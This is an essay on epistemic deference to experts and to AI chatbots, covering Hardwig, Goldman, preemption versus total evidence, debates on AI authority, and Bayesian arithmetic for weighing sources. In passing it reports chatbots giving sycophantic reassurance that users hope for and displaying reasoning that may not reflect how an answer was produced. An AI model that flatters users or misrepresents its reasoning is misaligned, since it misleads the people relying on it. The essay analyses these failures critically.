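Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper about charmed particles with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group of 40 physicists and technicians then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team got a particular number in their own paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole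 knows it.

He is less convincing when he says that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence that the expert's claim is true. He argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson hears that an expert has proved it. This is correct about the experts' case, but the layperson's own case does get stronger, because claims that experts say they have proved are true more often than claims picked at random.

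Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer if they have reason to think an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument itself. A layperson may also raise objections, but must let the experts judge them. Hardwig would ask his own doctor to help him find a good cardiologist, though he admits this only lengthens the chain of dependence. When experts disagree, he thinks the layperson must either suspend judgment or choose on a basis that isn't rational.

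### A novice facing two rival experts

Goldman thinks a novice can do better than that. His novice has no opinions about the field, or none worth relying on, and must decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust more. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help.

A novice can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because only people in the field can check most of the premises. But the novice may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while her opponent has none, and infer that she probably knows more. However, skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared industry spokesman to beat a real expert every time unless the expert is also good at debating.

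Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when more of them agree, but only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. A guru's followers add nothing to what the guru says. Goldman would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. Levy adds that outsiders can't easily judge independence, because good scientists rely on each other all the time and telling healthy reliance from groupthink takes knowledge of the field.

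*Appraisals by others* include degrees, professional licences and the opinions of people who know the experts' work. They are easy to look up, but their reliability depends on the people who give them. Goldman points out that the mental health professions have plenty of credentials despite Dawes's findings about therapists. In long-running disputes, both sides usually include people with impressive credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the campaigners who cast doubt on climate science.

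An expert's interests and biases can help a novice judge how far to trust them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to trust the company reports less, though some of the gap could exist because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. A novice can often find out who paid an expert, but a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, is much harder to detect.

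Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all, although judging it seems to require knowledge that a novice lacks. His solution is that novices can sometimes check later what only an expert can work out now. Only an astronomer can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get such questions right repeatedly can conclude that this person knows something special. Experts with a proven record can then vouch for the people they train. But novices often can't get hold of a record, and jurors can't go looking for one. Some records also leave out the important part, as when a driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing.

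Levy concludes that novices can use this evidence only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities will check an expert's university credentials, while someone who thinks the universities are corrupt will check different ones. Both are using Goldman's list, but the list doesn't show whose initial trust was well placed. Levy thinks a novice who tries to settle such a dispute makes the same mistake as a physicist who pronounces on epidemiology.

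He is probably right about disputes like the one over climate change, where one side has worked hard to look expert. As he explains, a dispute tends not to last when the experts' track records are public and easy to read. The long-running disputes are therefore the ones that Goldman's evidence has already failed to settle, which makes them a poor sample of the choices people face. A driver choosing between two mechanics, for example, can learn a lot from their records. Goldman also asks only whether a novice can justifiably trust one expert *more* than the other, and weak evidence can be enough for that.

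### Should an expert's verdict replace your own reasons?

A novice who has found an expert to trust must still decide what to do with their own opinion. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that the orders of a legitimate political authority replace a citizen's own reasons for acting. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry. Linda Zagzebski applies this idea to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and is not simply added to them. Under this view, called preemption, I still have my other reasons, but I don't use them to decide the question.

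Zagzebski holds that a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that adopting the authority's belief is more likely to give them a true belief than working it out themselves. It is also enough if they conscientiously judge that the authority's belief is more likely to survive their own careful reflection than one they work out themselves.

According to the total-evidence view, an expert's verdict is very strong evidence, but we should weigh it together with everything else we know. Its defenders include Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey says we should treat experts as advisers, as a jury does when it hears expert witnesses from both sides.

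Lackey's main objection to preemption concerns outrageous claims. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her other reasons, nothing she knows about men and women can count against it. Zagzebski discusses a similar case, in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She answers that the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey replies that the advice looks outrageous only when the patient compares it with what she already knows, and preemption was supposed to rule out this comparison. Lackey seems to be right, because if the patient's own knowledge can remove the doctor's authority whenever it is strong enough, she is still weighing the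 doctor's word against it.

Another of Lackey's objections is weaker. She says preemption would make white supremacists' beliefs rational, since someone who grew up among them could sincerely judge that the group is the best guide to the truth. But most of this person's other evidence also comes from the group, so weighing all of it might not lead to a better conclusion.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2016) finds preemption especially problematic when the authority and the layperson already hold the same belief, perhaps even for the same reasons. For example, a student might work through a proof and then learn that her professor accepts the theorem. On Zagzebski's view, the professor's word should now replace the proof as her reason for believing it. The student would lose the more valuable part of what she had, her understanding of why the theorem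 is true.

Philosophers who favor preemption disagree about Zagzebski's argument for it. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts that authorities give preemptive reasons but thinks she overlooks differences between political and epistemic authority. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) goes further and argues that Raz's arguments can't be extended to belief. One difference is that beliefs don't usually need the kind of coordination that traffic laws provide. Those laws have to replace drivers' own judgments because drivers would crash if each of them decided when to stop.

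Lackey acknowledges that preemption has one advantage. It doesn't rely on the non-expert, who is a less reliable judge than the expert, to weigh the expert's word against other evidence. Lackey imagines that she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own impressions, the prejudice that distorted her impressions may also distort the weighing.

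Lackey expects expert advisers to be able to explain their advice as well as be right. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda hasn't seen the test results and knows the diagnosis only from a competent colleague. Lackey thinks Matilda shouldn't simply assert the diagnosis, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions about it. That is a reasonable demand to make of a doctor, but the diagnosis is just as likely to be correct whether or not Matilda can explain it. Lackey's suggestion that laypeople can choose between disagreeing experts by looking for the one who explains things clearly and listens well has the same problem, since a charming quack can do both. In *Experts*, Grundmann gives the opposite case of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of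 them. He would have been a frustrating adviser, but it would have been foolish to ignore his answers.

### The track-record argument in numbers

The most important argument for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose an authority is right more often than I am, and I give its verdict extra weight but sometimes still go with my own. I then make mistakes at the authority's rate when I follow it and at my own higher rate when I don't, so I would do best to follow it every time.

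Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes.

To test the argument, take 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The authority answers 90% of them correctly and the novice 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are:

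| | Novice right | Novice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority right | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Authority wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Suppose first that the novice has no way to spot the authority's errors. The two disagree on 420 questions, and the authority is right on 360 of them. A novice who always follows the authority gets 900 right. Overriding it on a random tenth of their disagreements gains 6 right answers and loses 36, which leaves 870. Overriding it on half of them leaves 750. These losses would be the same even if their mistakes were related, because the authority's total is 300 higher than the novice's, so it must be right on 300 more of their disagreements.

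Raz is therefore right about this case, but it doesn't follow that the authority's word should replace the novice's own reasons. Lackey points out that a novice could follow the authority every time simply by giving its word enough weight to outweigh their other reasons. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly here would do that, since the authority is right in six out of seven disagreements. The novice's opinion would still be useful for deciding how confident to be. When the two agree, they are right 93% of the time (540 out of 580). When they disagree, the authority is right only 86% of the time. A novice who needs to be 90% sure before taking a risk could go ahead in the first case and get a second opinion in the second. A novice who ignored their own opinion would be 90% sure in both cases.

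Now suppose that the novice does better than the authority on 50 of the 1,000 questions and can recognise which ones. For example, a patient may remember her past reactions to drugs better than her doctor does. If the novice gets 45 of these 50 right and the authority gets 25, with their overall scores unchanged, always following the authority is no longer the best policy. It still gives 900 right answers, but following the authority except on these 50 gives 920, because the novice gains 45 and loses 25.

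The improvement is only two percentage points, and it could never exceed five because the exceptions make up 5% of the questions. It also depends on the novice recognising those exceptions. On the other 950 questions, the authority is right 92% of the time and the novice 58%, so each one that the novice wrongly treats as an exception loses about a third of a right answer on average. If the novice recognises all 50 exceptions but also overrides the authority on 60 ordinary questions, the gain disappears. With 100 such mistakes, the total falls to about 886 right answers, fewer than if the novice had never overridden the authority.

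Lackey suggests three alternatives to always deferring to an authority: following it except when you know it is wrong, except when you are certain it is wrong, or except when what it says is highly doubtful. She claims that all three would give better results. Only the first is guaranteed to help, because nobody can know something false. A novice can be certain or doubtful and still be mistaken, so the other two help only if the novice is right more often than the authority on those questions.

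Raz included a condition that no other relevant information is available, and the 50 questions violate it. A defender of preemption could say that the authority was not an authority on those questions and that the novice should defer completely on the rest, which would produce the same 920 right answers. But the novice has to use their own knowledge to decide where the authority's competence ends, so the total-evidence view better describes what the novice is doing.

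A novice should normally adopt the expert's answer and override it only with a specific reason to expect to do better on that kind of question. Knowing that the expert sometimes makes mistakes isn't enough. Nor is it enough that the answer seems wrong, since in the example 360 of the 420 answers that seemed wrong to the novice were right. A patient who remembers being rushed to hospital after taking penicillin has a specific reason to reject her doctor's statement that she has never reacted to it. But if she just finds his diagnosis hard to believe, she would do better to ask another doctor than to trust her own diagnosis.

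## Philosophical arguments about whether an AI system can be an authority

Raz, Zagzebski and Lackey wrote about governments, doctors and pastors, which are all people or groups of people with beliefs. A chatbot probably has no beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be an epistemic authority without them, and about how users should treat its answers if it can.

### The argument that models know nothing

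The philosopher Rico Hauswald discussed the main argument against AI authorities in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sums it up roughly like this:

1. An epistemic authority in a domain knows or understands much more about it than novices do.
2. Knowing and understanding require mental states such as belief, and language models have none.
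3. So language models can't be epistemic authorities.

Someone could reject the second premise. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current systems have no mental states but admits that nobody can be certain. Hauswald instead rejects the first premise. He notices that people relate to language models much as novices relate to human authorities, and he sees three possible responses: deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. He chooses the third. In his account, people defer to a model when they treat its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what to believe. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably connected with the truth.

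Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also drops the requirement of belief. Lange argues that any definition of authority that excludes AI systems must be wrong, because it is so plausible that they already serve as authorities. This is too quick. People also consult horoscopes, so deference alone doesn't make a source an authority. The case for treating a medical imaging system as an authority rests on its accuracy.

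Bell objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so the definition would make them an authority on it, and "authority" would mean no more than "reliable source". Hauswald could answer by requiring an authority to be able to answer many different questions in a domain, which would exclude tree rings but not pharmacists or chatbots. This requirement would also make authority harder to establish, since a source that answers many questions may be reliable on only some of them.

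*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that highly accurate predictions cannot give people a duty to rely on an AI system. It uses virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities and character, to argue that no AI system can have genuine expertise. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a similar argument by claiming that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert.

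Distinguishing authority from expertise is useful because authority is relative. Lange points out that an expert must know more than most people, while an authority only has to know much more than the person who consults it. A chatbot could therefore be an authority on drug interactions for a patient but not for the patient's pharmacist.

### Bullshit and responsibility

Mizrahi gives two reasons for refusing to call language models authorities. One is that they may be "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires attention to the truth. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), argues that a chatbot cannot have this concern, and that telling it to answer truthfully only adds words to its input.

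A lack of concern for truth is a good reason to distrust a person. A salesman who doesn't care whether his claims are true will say whatever sells. But a machine can be reliable without that concern, as a pharmacy's label printer is when its labels are right nearly every time. Hauswald's *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* appeared in early 2026 as a reply to Mizrahi in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, which had published Mizrahi's paper. Frankfurt's definition of bullshit gives no reason to think such machines can't be reliable. Training can reward a model for correct answers in mathematics without giving it any concern for truth.

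In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes an account of bullshit in language models based only on the quality of their output. Researchers could then test the claim that a model is a bullshit machine, and the claim might be true of its answers about new drugs but false of its answers about arithmetic.

Mizrahi's other reason is that a model can't take responsibility for its outputs, and nobody can hold it accountable for them. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly claim that a machine's "assertions" justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Sparrow et al. also worry that people will have to answer for claims they never made.

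This seems too strong as a claim about belief. A forester can be justified in believing what a tree's rings show, even though nobody accepts responsibility for them. The rings don't assert anything, but it is hard to see why equally reliable information should be worse evidence when it is put into sentences.

Responsibility does matter in other ways. A pharmacist who could lose their licence has a reason to be careful, so accountability is some evidence of reliability when there is no better evidence. A patient harmed by a pharmacist's mistake also knows whom to complain to. If nobody accepts responsibility for a chatbot's answer, the answer is no less likely to be true, but the patient bears more of the consequences of an error and should want to be surer before acting on it.

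### Testimony or an instrument reading?

On the standard view, only humans can testify, because testimony requires an intention to communicate. A chatbot's answer would therefore not count as testimony, although it looks more like a pharmacist's testimony than a thermometer reading. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) defends a middle position, quasi-testimony, which allows that devices can assert or testify under some conditions without treating them as the same as people.

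Ori Freiman later introduced the term "AI-testimony". According to Bell, it means an output that states or implies something, that no human took a direct part in producing, and that people experience much as they experience human testimony. Bell tests this definition with the example of a student who generates several essays about the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. The professor realises that an AI system wrote the essay but still learns something about Soviet media from it. The essay may not count as AI-testimony because the student selected it, but the professor still has to decide whether to believe an AI system's claims.

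The choice of category could matter in practice if it changed whether people need evidence before trusting a chatbot. On Reid's view, people may believe testimony until they have a reason not to. If that applied to chatbots, the patient could believe the answer about verapamil and Paxlovid without knowing anything about ChatGPT's record. Mizrahi mentions He and Yang's version of this view for AI, which says that a belief based on an AI system's statement is justified, absent contrary evidence, if the system has robust tendencies towards truth and caution. This doesn't help the patient much, because the patient doesn't know whether ChatGPT has those tendencies. Reid also based this default trust on a human instinct to tell the truth, and predicting text doesn't give a chatbot that instinct. So trust in a chatbot should start with evidence about its reliability, whatever philosophers call its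 output.

People usually get such evidence about machines by using them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, give the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating its cycle times. Its owner soon learns to ignore the estimate because every cycle shows how wrong it was. Chatbot users often get no such correction. For example, a patient who takes two interacting drugs and feels dizzy may blame the illness rather than the drugs.

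Majszak and Sartori suggest that AI systems may be a new case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Chatbots fit this description well because they answer open questions as an expert does, and researchers can test them as they would an instrument. Researchers can put the same thousand questions to each chatbot several times, which few human experts would agree to.

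### Why the usual checks fail

Magnus describes five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them.

Magnus says that a chatbot can't be an established authority for people to rely on, because it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world they are talking about. A chatbot trained on chess games and conversations about chess might play quite well, but it might also make illegal moves or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. In a contrary case that Magnus discusses, researchers trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training mixes such records with everything else people write, including analysis of Shakespeare's *Othello*.

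This shows how a chatbot could go wrong, but not how often it does. Part of the argument is also out of date. Magnus says that accurate citation is a task for a database search, and many chatbots now run searches before they answer.

Readers can't judge a chatbot's reliability by its style, because chatbots write fluently about subjects they get wrong. Judging a claim by its plausibility works only for rejecting it. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and got the reply that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name that this is wrong. But plausibility alone isn't a reason to believe an answer, since a chatbot may present a guess in the same way as a fact.

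People also test a source on things they already know and, if it gets those right, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", though it has nothing to do with stated confidence. The test works with human experts because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's does. But ChatGPT could give a good answer about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and then a false one about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention. Someone who tests a chatbot this way should therefore choose questions as obscure as the one they need answered.

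The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who will check traditional sources anyway doesn't need a chatbot. But finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. A patient who doesn't know what a rash is called can't look it up. A chatbot may suggest a name, and the patient can then compare the rash with the description on a medical site.

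Magnus also thinks giving a single rate of true answers for chatbots makes no sense, because the rate depends on the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. This doesn't rule out testing one version on one kind of question. Magnus's conclusion is more modest than some of the arguments for it. The five methods may not be the only ones, so their failure doesn't prove that nobody can trust a chatbot.

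### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange asks what a user should do once an AI system qualifies as an authority. One answer is *AI preemptionism*, which extends preemption from human authorities to AI systems and rests on the same track-record argument. Lange thinks the view is especially attractive for AI because some systems built for narrow tasks are very accurate and don't get tired.

Lange nevertheless rejects it, because three familiar objections to preemption get worse when users can't see how a system reaches its outputs:

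- **Uncritical deference.** An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. If the system has an excellent record, the user may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- **Entrenchment.** People can get stuck with a bad authority. With a human one, they may notice bias or contradictions. An AI system can influence what they see in the first place, and Lange says that it shows no hesitation or self-doubt.
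- **Lost reasons.** A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with a verdict and no understanding of it.

The first objection applies less to chatbots than Lange suggests, because patients can often see what they told the chatbot, and so what they left out. AI systems also give more warning than the second objection implies, since researchers can measure a model's confidence and how well that confidence predicts errors. The third objection identifies a serious problem for a doctor, who has to explain the diagnosis and notice when it no longer fits. But even if the doctor understands the diagnosis less well, it may still be more accurate than the doctor's own.

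Lange's alternative is a version of the total-evidence view. The user should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference if one of four conditions holds:

1. **Domain mismatch:** the claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
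4. **Missing evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

When none of these holds, the user defers, as preemptionism recommends, so the two views differ less in practice than in theory. Lange's rule is close to the one that the track-record arithmetic supported for human experts, which was to follow the better source unless one has a specific reason to expect to do better.

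The second condition needs care because every source makes errors, and the direction of those errors matters. GPT-5 flagged far more drug interactions in intensive-care patients than the hospital reference tool. If many of those warnings were false alarms and it rarely missed a real danger, its warnings would be weak evidence, but the absence of a warning would be quite reassuring. A user who ignored its output altogether would then lose useful information.

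For the fourth condition, Lange suggests giving the system the missing evidence and asking again. For example, a patient might add that they have kidney disease. This is sensible as long as the patient states the fact without hinting at the answer they expect.

The four conditions apply only once a system has qualified as an authority, and Lange thinks that few current systems easily do. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its domain and continuing checks on its reliability, and its users need some way to notice when one of the conditions holds. Single-purpose medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation come close. The version of ChatGPT that missed the danger of taking verapamil with Paxlovid did not qualify, so Lange's default never applied to it.

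Lange also claims that the rule maintains human experts' skills, because they have to watch for exceptions. This is doubtful, since a radiologist who defers unless something looks wrong will read few scans unaided and may slowly get worse at noticing when something is wrong. A hospital that wanted to preserve her skill would have to make her read some scans before showing her the system's result.

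Lange's case for human oversight has a similar limit, because overseers improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Lange argues more convincingly that a user who refuses to defer to a system with no good record is reasonable and may have nothing against new technology.

### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that models shouldn't count as epistemic agents, however much their answers resemble ours. They compare human and model judgment at seven stages and find a mismatch at every one. People start from perception and models from text. The two also differ in how they break down a situation, draw on experience, pursue goals, reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty and apply values. The researchers describe text generation as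 a random walk from word to word, in which nothing separates true continuations from false ones.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a condition they call "Epistemia", in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation. The user feels that they know something without having judged it. The researchers say this happens even when the answers are accurate.

But a patient who takes a pharmacist's word hasn't evaluated the answer either, and Hardwig showed that this kind of dependence can be rational. The pharmacist has evaluated it, whereas with a chatbot someone else has to, such as researchers who test its answers about drugs. If they test them well, the patient can rely on their work without repeating it.

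The claim that models lack any internal sign of uncertainty can be measured. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that "I'm not sure" is only words when a model produces it. The phrase would still be useful to a patient if it appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that, because of the mismatch in perception, a model reading a transcript may miss a threat that anyone in the room would have heard in the speaker's voice. Similarly, a pharmacist on the phone may notice that a caller is short of breath, but a chatbot that receives only typed text can't take this into account unless the caller mentions it. This is a common way for Lange's fourth condition to hold.

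In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic AI agent by two abilities, setting aside what goes on inside the model. It can pursue goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input, and it can change the information that other people and systems rely on. They argue that to deserve trust, such an agent must show that it is competent, behave in ways that would be virtues in a person, such as admitting the limits of its knowledge, and make falsifiable claims. To meet the falsifiability condition, it should be able to explain on request how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would show the conclusion to be wrong.

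The paper comes from Google DeepMind and Google Research, and Google has an interest in people trusting such agents. The paper still sets a demanding standard. Marchal and colleagues say that the reasoning current models display can be a plausible justification for an answer that was already determined.

They also warn that AI agents could make one claim appear to come from several independent sources. A user who follows Lange's third condition could then mistake repetition for agreement, or a single incorrect source for several conflicting authorities.

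### Displayed reasoning as an invitation to defer

Many chatbots show users some of the model's intermediate reasoning, known as its chain of thought, or a summary of it. Lack and colleagues argue that this can lead people to defer for bad reasons. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem to think, and so seem able to take over a judgment. Deference becomes likely when the user also believes that the system is better informed or more intelligent than they are. The appearance of thinking isn't enough by itself, since people don't defer to everyone who can think.

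The text an AI system displays may not match the process that produced its answer. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues admit that the evidence from everyday use is largely anecdotal.

They want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, while Marchal and colleagues want agents to give better ones. Suppose a chatbot approves too large a dose of paracetamol, as GPT-4o-mini did, and explains that the daily total is within the limit. Someone who knows that there is also a limit for a single dose can see what the chatbot left out, but others may find the explanation reassuring, although it is no evidence that the chatbot checked everything that matters.

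So the advice not to ask for reasons goes too far. A reason is useful when it gives the user something to check, such as a figure to look up on the packet. Lack and colleagues are right that the user shouldn't trust an answer more just because it comes with a long or careful-looking explanation.

They suggest a better basis for trust, from medicine. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good clinical studies show that they work. Studies can support the use of an AI system in the same way, but only for what they covered, so a system that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may still be poor at finding rarer diseases.

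### Which disputes would change what a user does

Hauswald and Mizrahi could agree on how often a chatbot is right about drug interactions and still disagree about whether to call it an authority. A patient using the chatbot needs to know its error rate but doesn't need to settle that disagreement. Whether the chatbot has beliefs matters to the patient only if beliefs would make its answers more reliable, and any such effect would already show up in a test of those answers.

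Bell similarly argues that widening the definition of authority to include two AI systems doesn't show someone unfamiliar with a field which one is better. Bell proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, and keeping only the conclusions that don't depend on human features it lacks. Most of Goldman's advice to novices meets this condition, because track records, independent agreement and signs of bias all bear on whether a source is right, even if it has no beliefs. The analogy is less helpful with questions about how a system works, such as whether it retrieves documents before answering.

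The dispute over default trust does affect the patient, who either believes the chatbot until something goes wrong or asks for its track record first. The dispute over opacity also affects the patient. Bell describes the philosopher Amber Ross's conditions for deferring to an AI system whose workings nobody can follow, which Ross adapted from Hardwig. The conditions are that neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the scale required, that transparent systems can't practically do it, and that nobody can explain the opaque system well enough in the time available. Ross treats these as minimum requirements, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that deference is justified.

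They are too strict as a general rule, because an opaque system might be far more accurate than a transparent one that can also do the job. But they fit the case of the patient with verapamil and Paxlovid well, because the leaflet in the box already lists the dangerous combinations and the patient can read it in a few minutes.

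## Probability models of how much a source's word should count

Walton's critical questions show what can strengthen or weaken an argument from expert opinion, but not by how much. Anyone willing to describe the source in numbers can calculate the amount with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability.

Suppose the patient on verapamil has heard that Paxlovid interacts with many heart drugs, and so thinks there is only a 30% chance that the two drugs do not interact. The chatbot then answers that they do not. How confident should the patient now be that the chatbot is right?

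### The weight of a single answer

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would give this answer if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would give the same answer if the claim were false. An answer that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of the claim unchanged.

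Working out the ratio takes some account of how the source goes right and wrong. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proposed a simple one for scientific instruments. With probability *r*, the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise it is no better than a randomiser, and it affirms the claim with probability *a* whether or not the claim is true. This gives two probabilities:

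- If the claim is true, the source affirms it with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*.
- If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would affirm it, so the probability is (1 − *r*)*a*.

With *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The patient's odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79%. The drugs do in fact interact, so the patient has moved closer to a false belief despite reasoning correctly. People who reason correctly with these numbers will still reach the wrong conclusion about 21% of the time.

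The reliability *r* is lower than the source's accuracy. A source with *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5 is right 90% of the time, because half of its guesses are right.

Now suppose that the chatbot tends to reassure people, so that when it is guessing it answers "no interaction" 90% of the time. Raising *a* to 0.9 cuts the likelihood ratio to about 5.4 and the patient's final probability to 70%. The chatbot is as likely to be reliable as before, but its reassurance is worth less because it would often have given it anyway. A warning from the same chatbot would be worth more:

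| Chance of "no interaction" when guessing (*a*) | Probability of no interaction after "no interaction" | Probability of no interaction after "they interact" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 1% |

The top row resembles GPT-5 in the intensive-care test, where it warned about far more drug pairs than the reference tool. Sycophancy pushes a model towards the bottom row whenever the question reveals which answer the patient hopes for. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which even users who reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule sometimes became almost certain of a falsehood after talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

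An answer is also evidence about how reliable the source is. The patient thought the drugs were unlikely to be safe together, and so expected a reliable chatbot to answer "no interaction" with a probability of only 30%, compared with 50% for a chatbot that was guessing. After hearing that answer, the patient should lower the probability that the chatbot is reliable from 80% to 71%.

People similarly let the source affect how far they believe a claim, and let the claim affect how reliable they think the source is. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found this in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, where they gave participants expected or unexpected claims from a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. For example, an expected claim was that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and an unexpected one was that valium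 is.

Trusting a source less when it contradicts what you believe is reasonable up to a point, but it can protect a mistaken belief from correction. Someone who is wrongly sure that vaccines are dangerous will lose some trust in every doctor who says otherwise.

Under the rule in *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), a source that contradicts you should make you switch sides only if its accuracy is higher than your own confidence. For example, a patient who is 70% sure that two drugs interact should switch if a chatbot with 90% accuracy disagrees. The rule works for sources that are equally accurate whichever answer is true. Status matters only as a clue to accuracy, and it adds nothing once the accuracy is known. An anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90% on similar cases should change most people's minds, while a senior expert with an audited accuracy of 50% shouldn't change anyone's.

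### A second source that may be copying the first

Suppose the patient asks a second source with the same *r* and *a*, and it also answers "no interaction". If the two sources are independent, meaning that one's mistakes don't help predict the other's, the patient can multiply the odds by 9 again, which raises the probability from 79% to about 97%.

If the second source only copies the first, it would agree whether the first was right or wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 79%.

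Many real sources fall in between. Suppose that the second source copies the first half the time and otherwise works out its own answer:

- If the first source is right, the second agrees with it 95% of the time: 50% by copying, and 90% of the other 50% by getting the answer right.
- If the first source is wrong, the second agrees with it 55% of the time: 50% by copying, and 10% of the other 50% by making the same mistake.

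The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 55, or about 1.7, which raises the patient's probability to about 87%. Four such sources, each deciding separately whether to copy, together add about as much as one independent source.

If the half-copying source disagrees with the first, though, its answer counts in full. It can't have copied an answer it contradicts, so it must have worked out its own. Its likelihood ratio is then 1 to 9, which cancels the first answer and returns the patient's probability to 30%.

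Goldman uses the same reasoning to explain why a guru's followers add no evidence to what the guru says. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls an expert who isn't a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or even 40%, still adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

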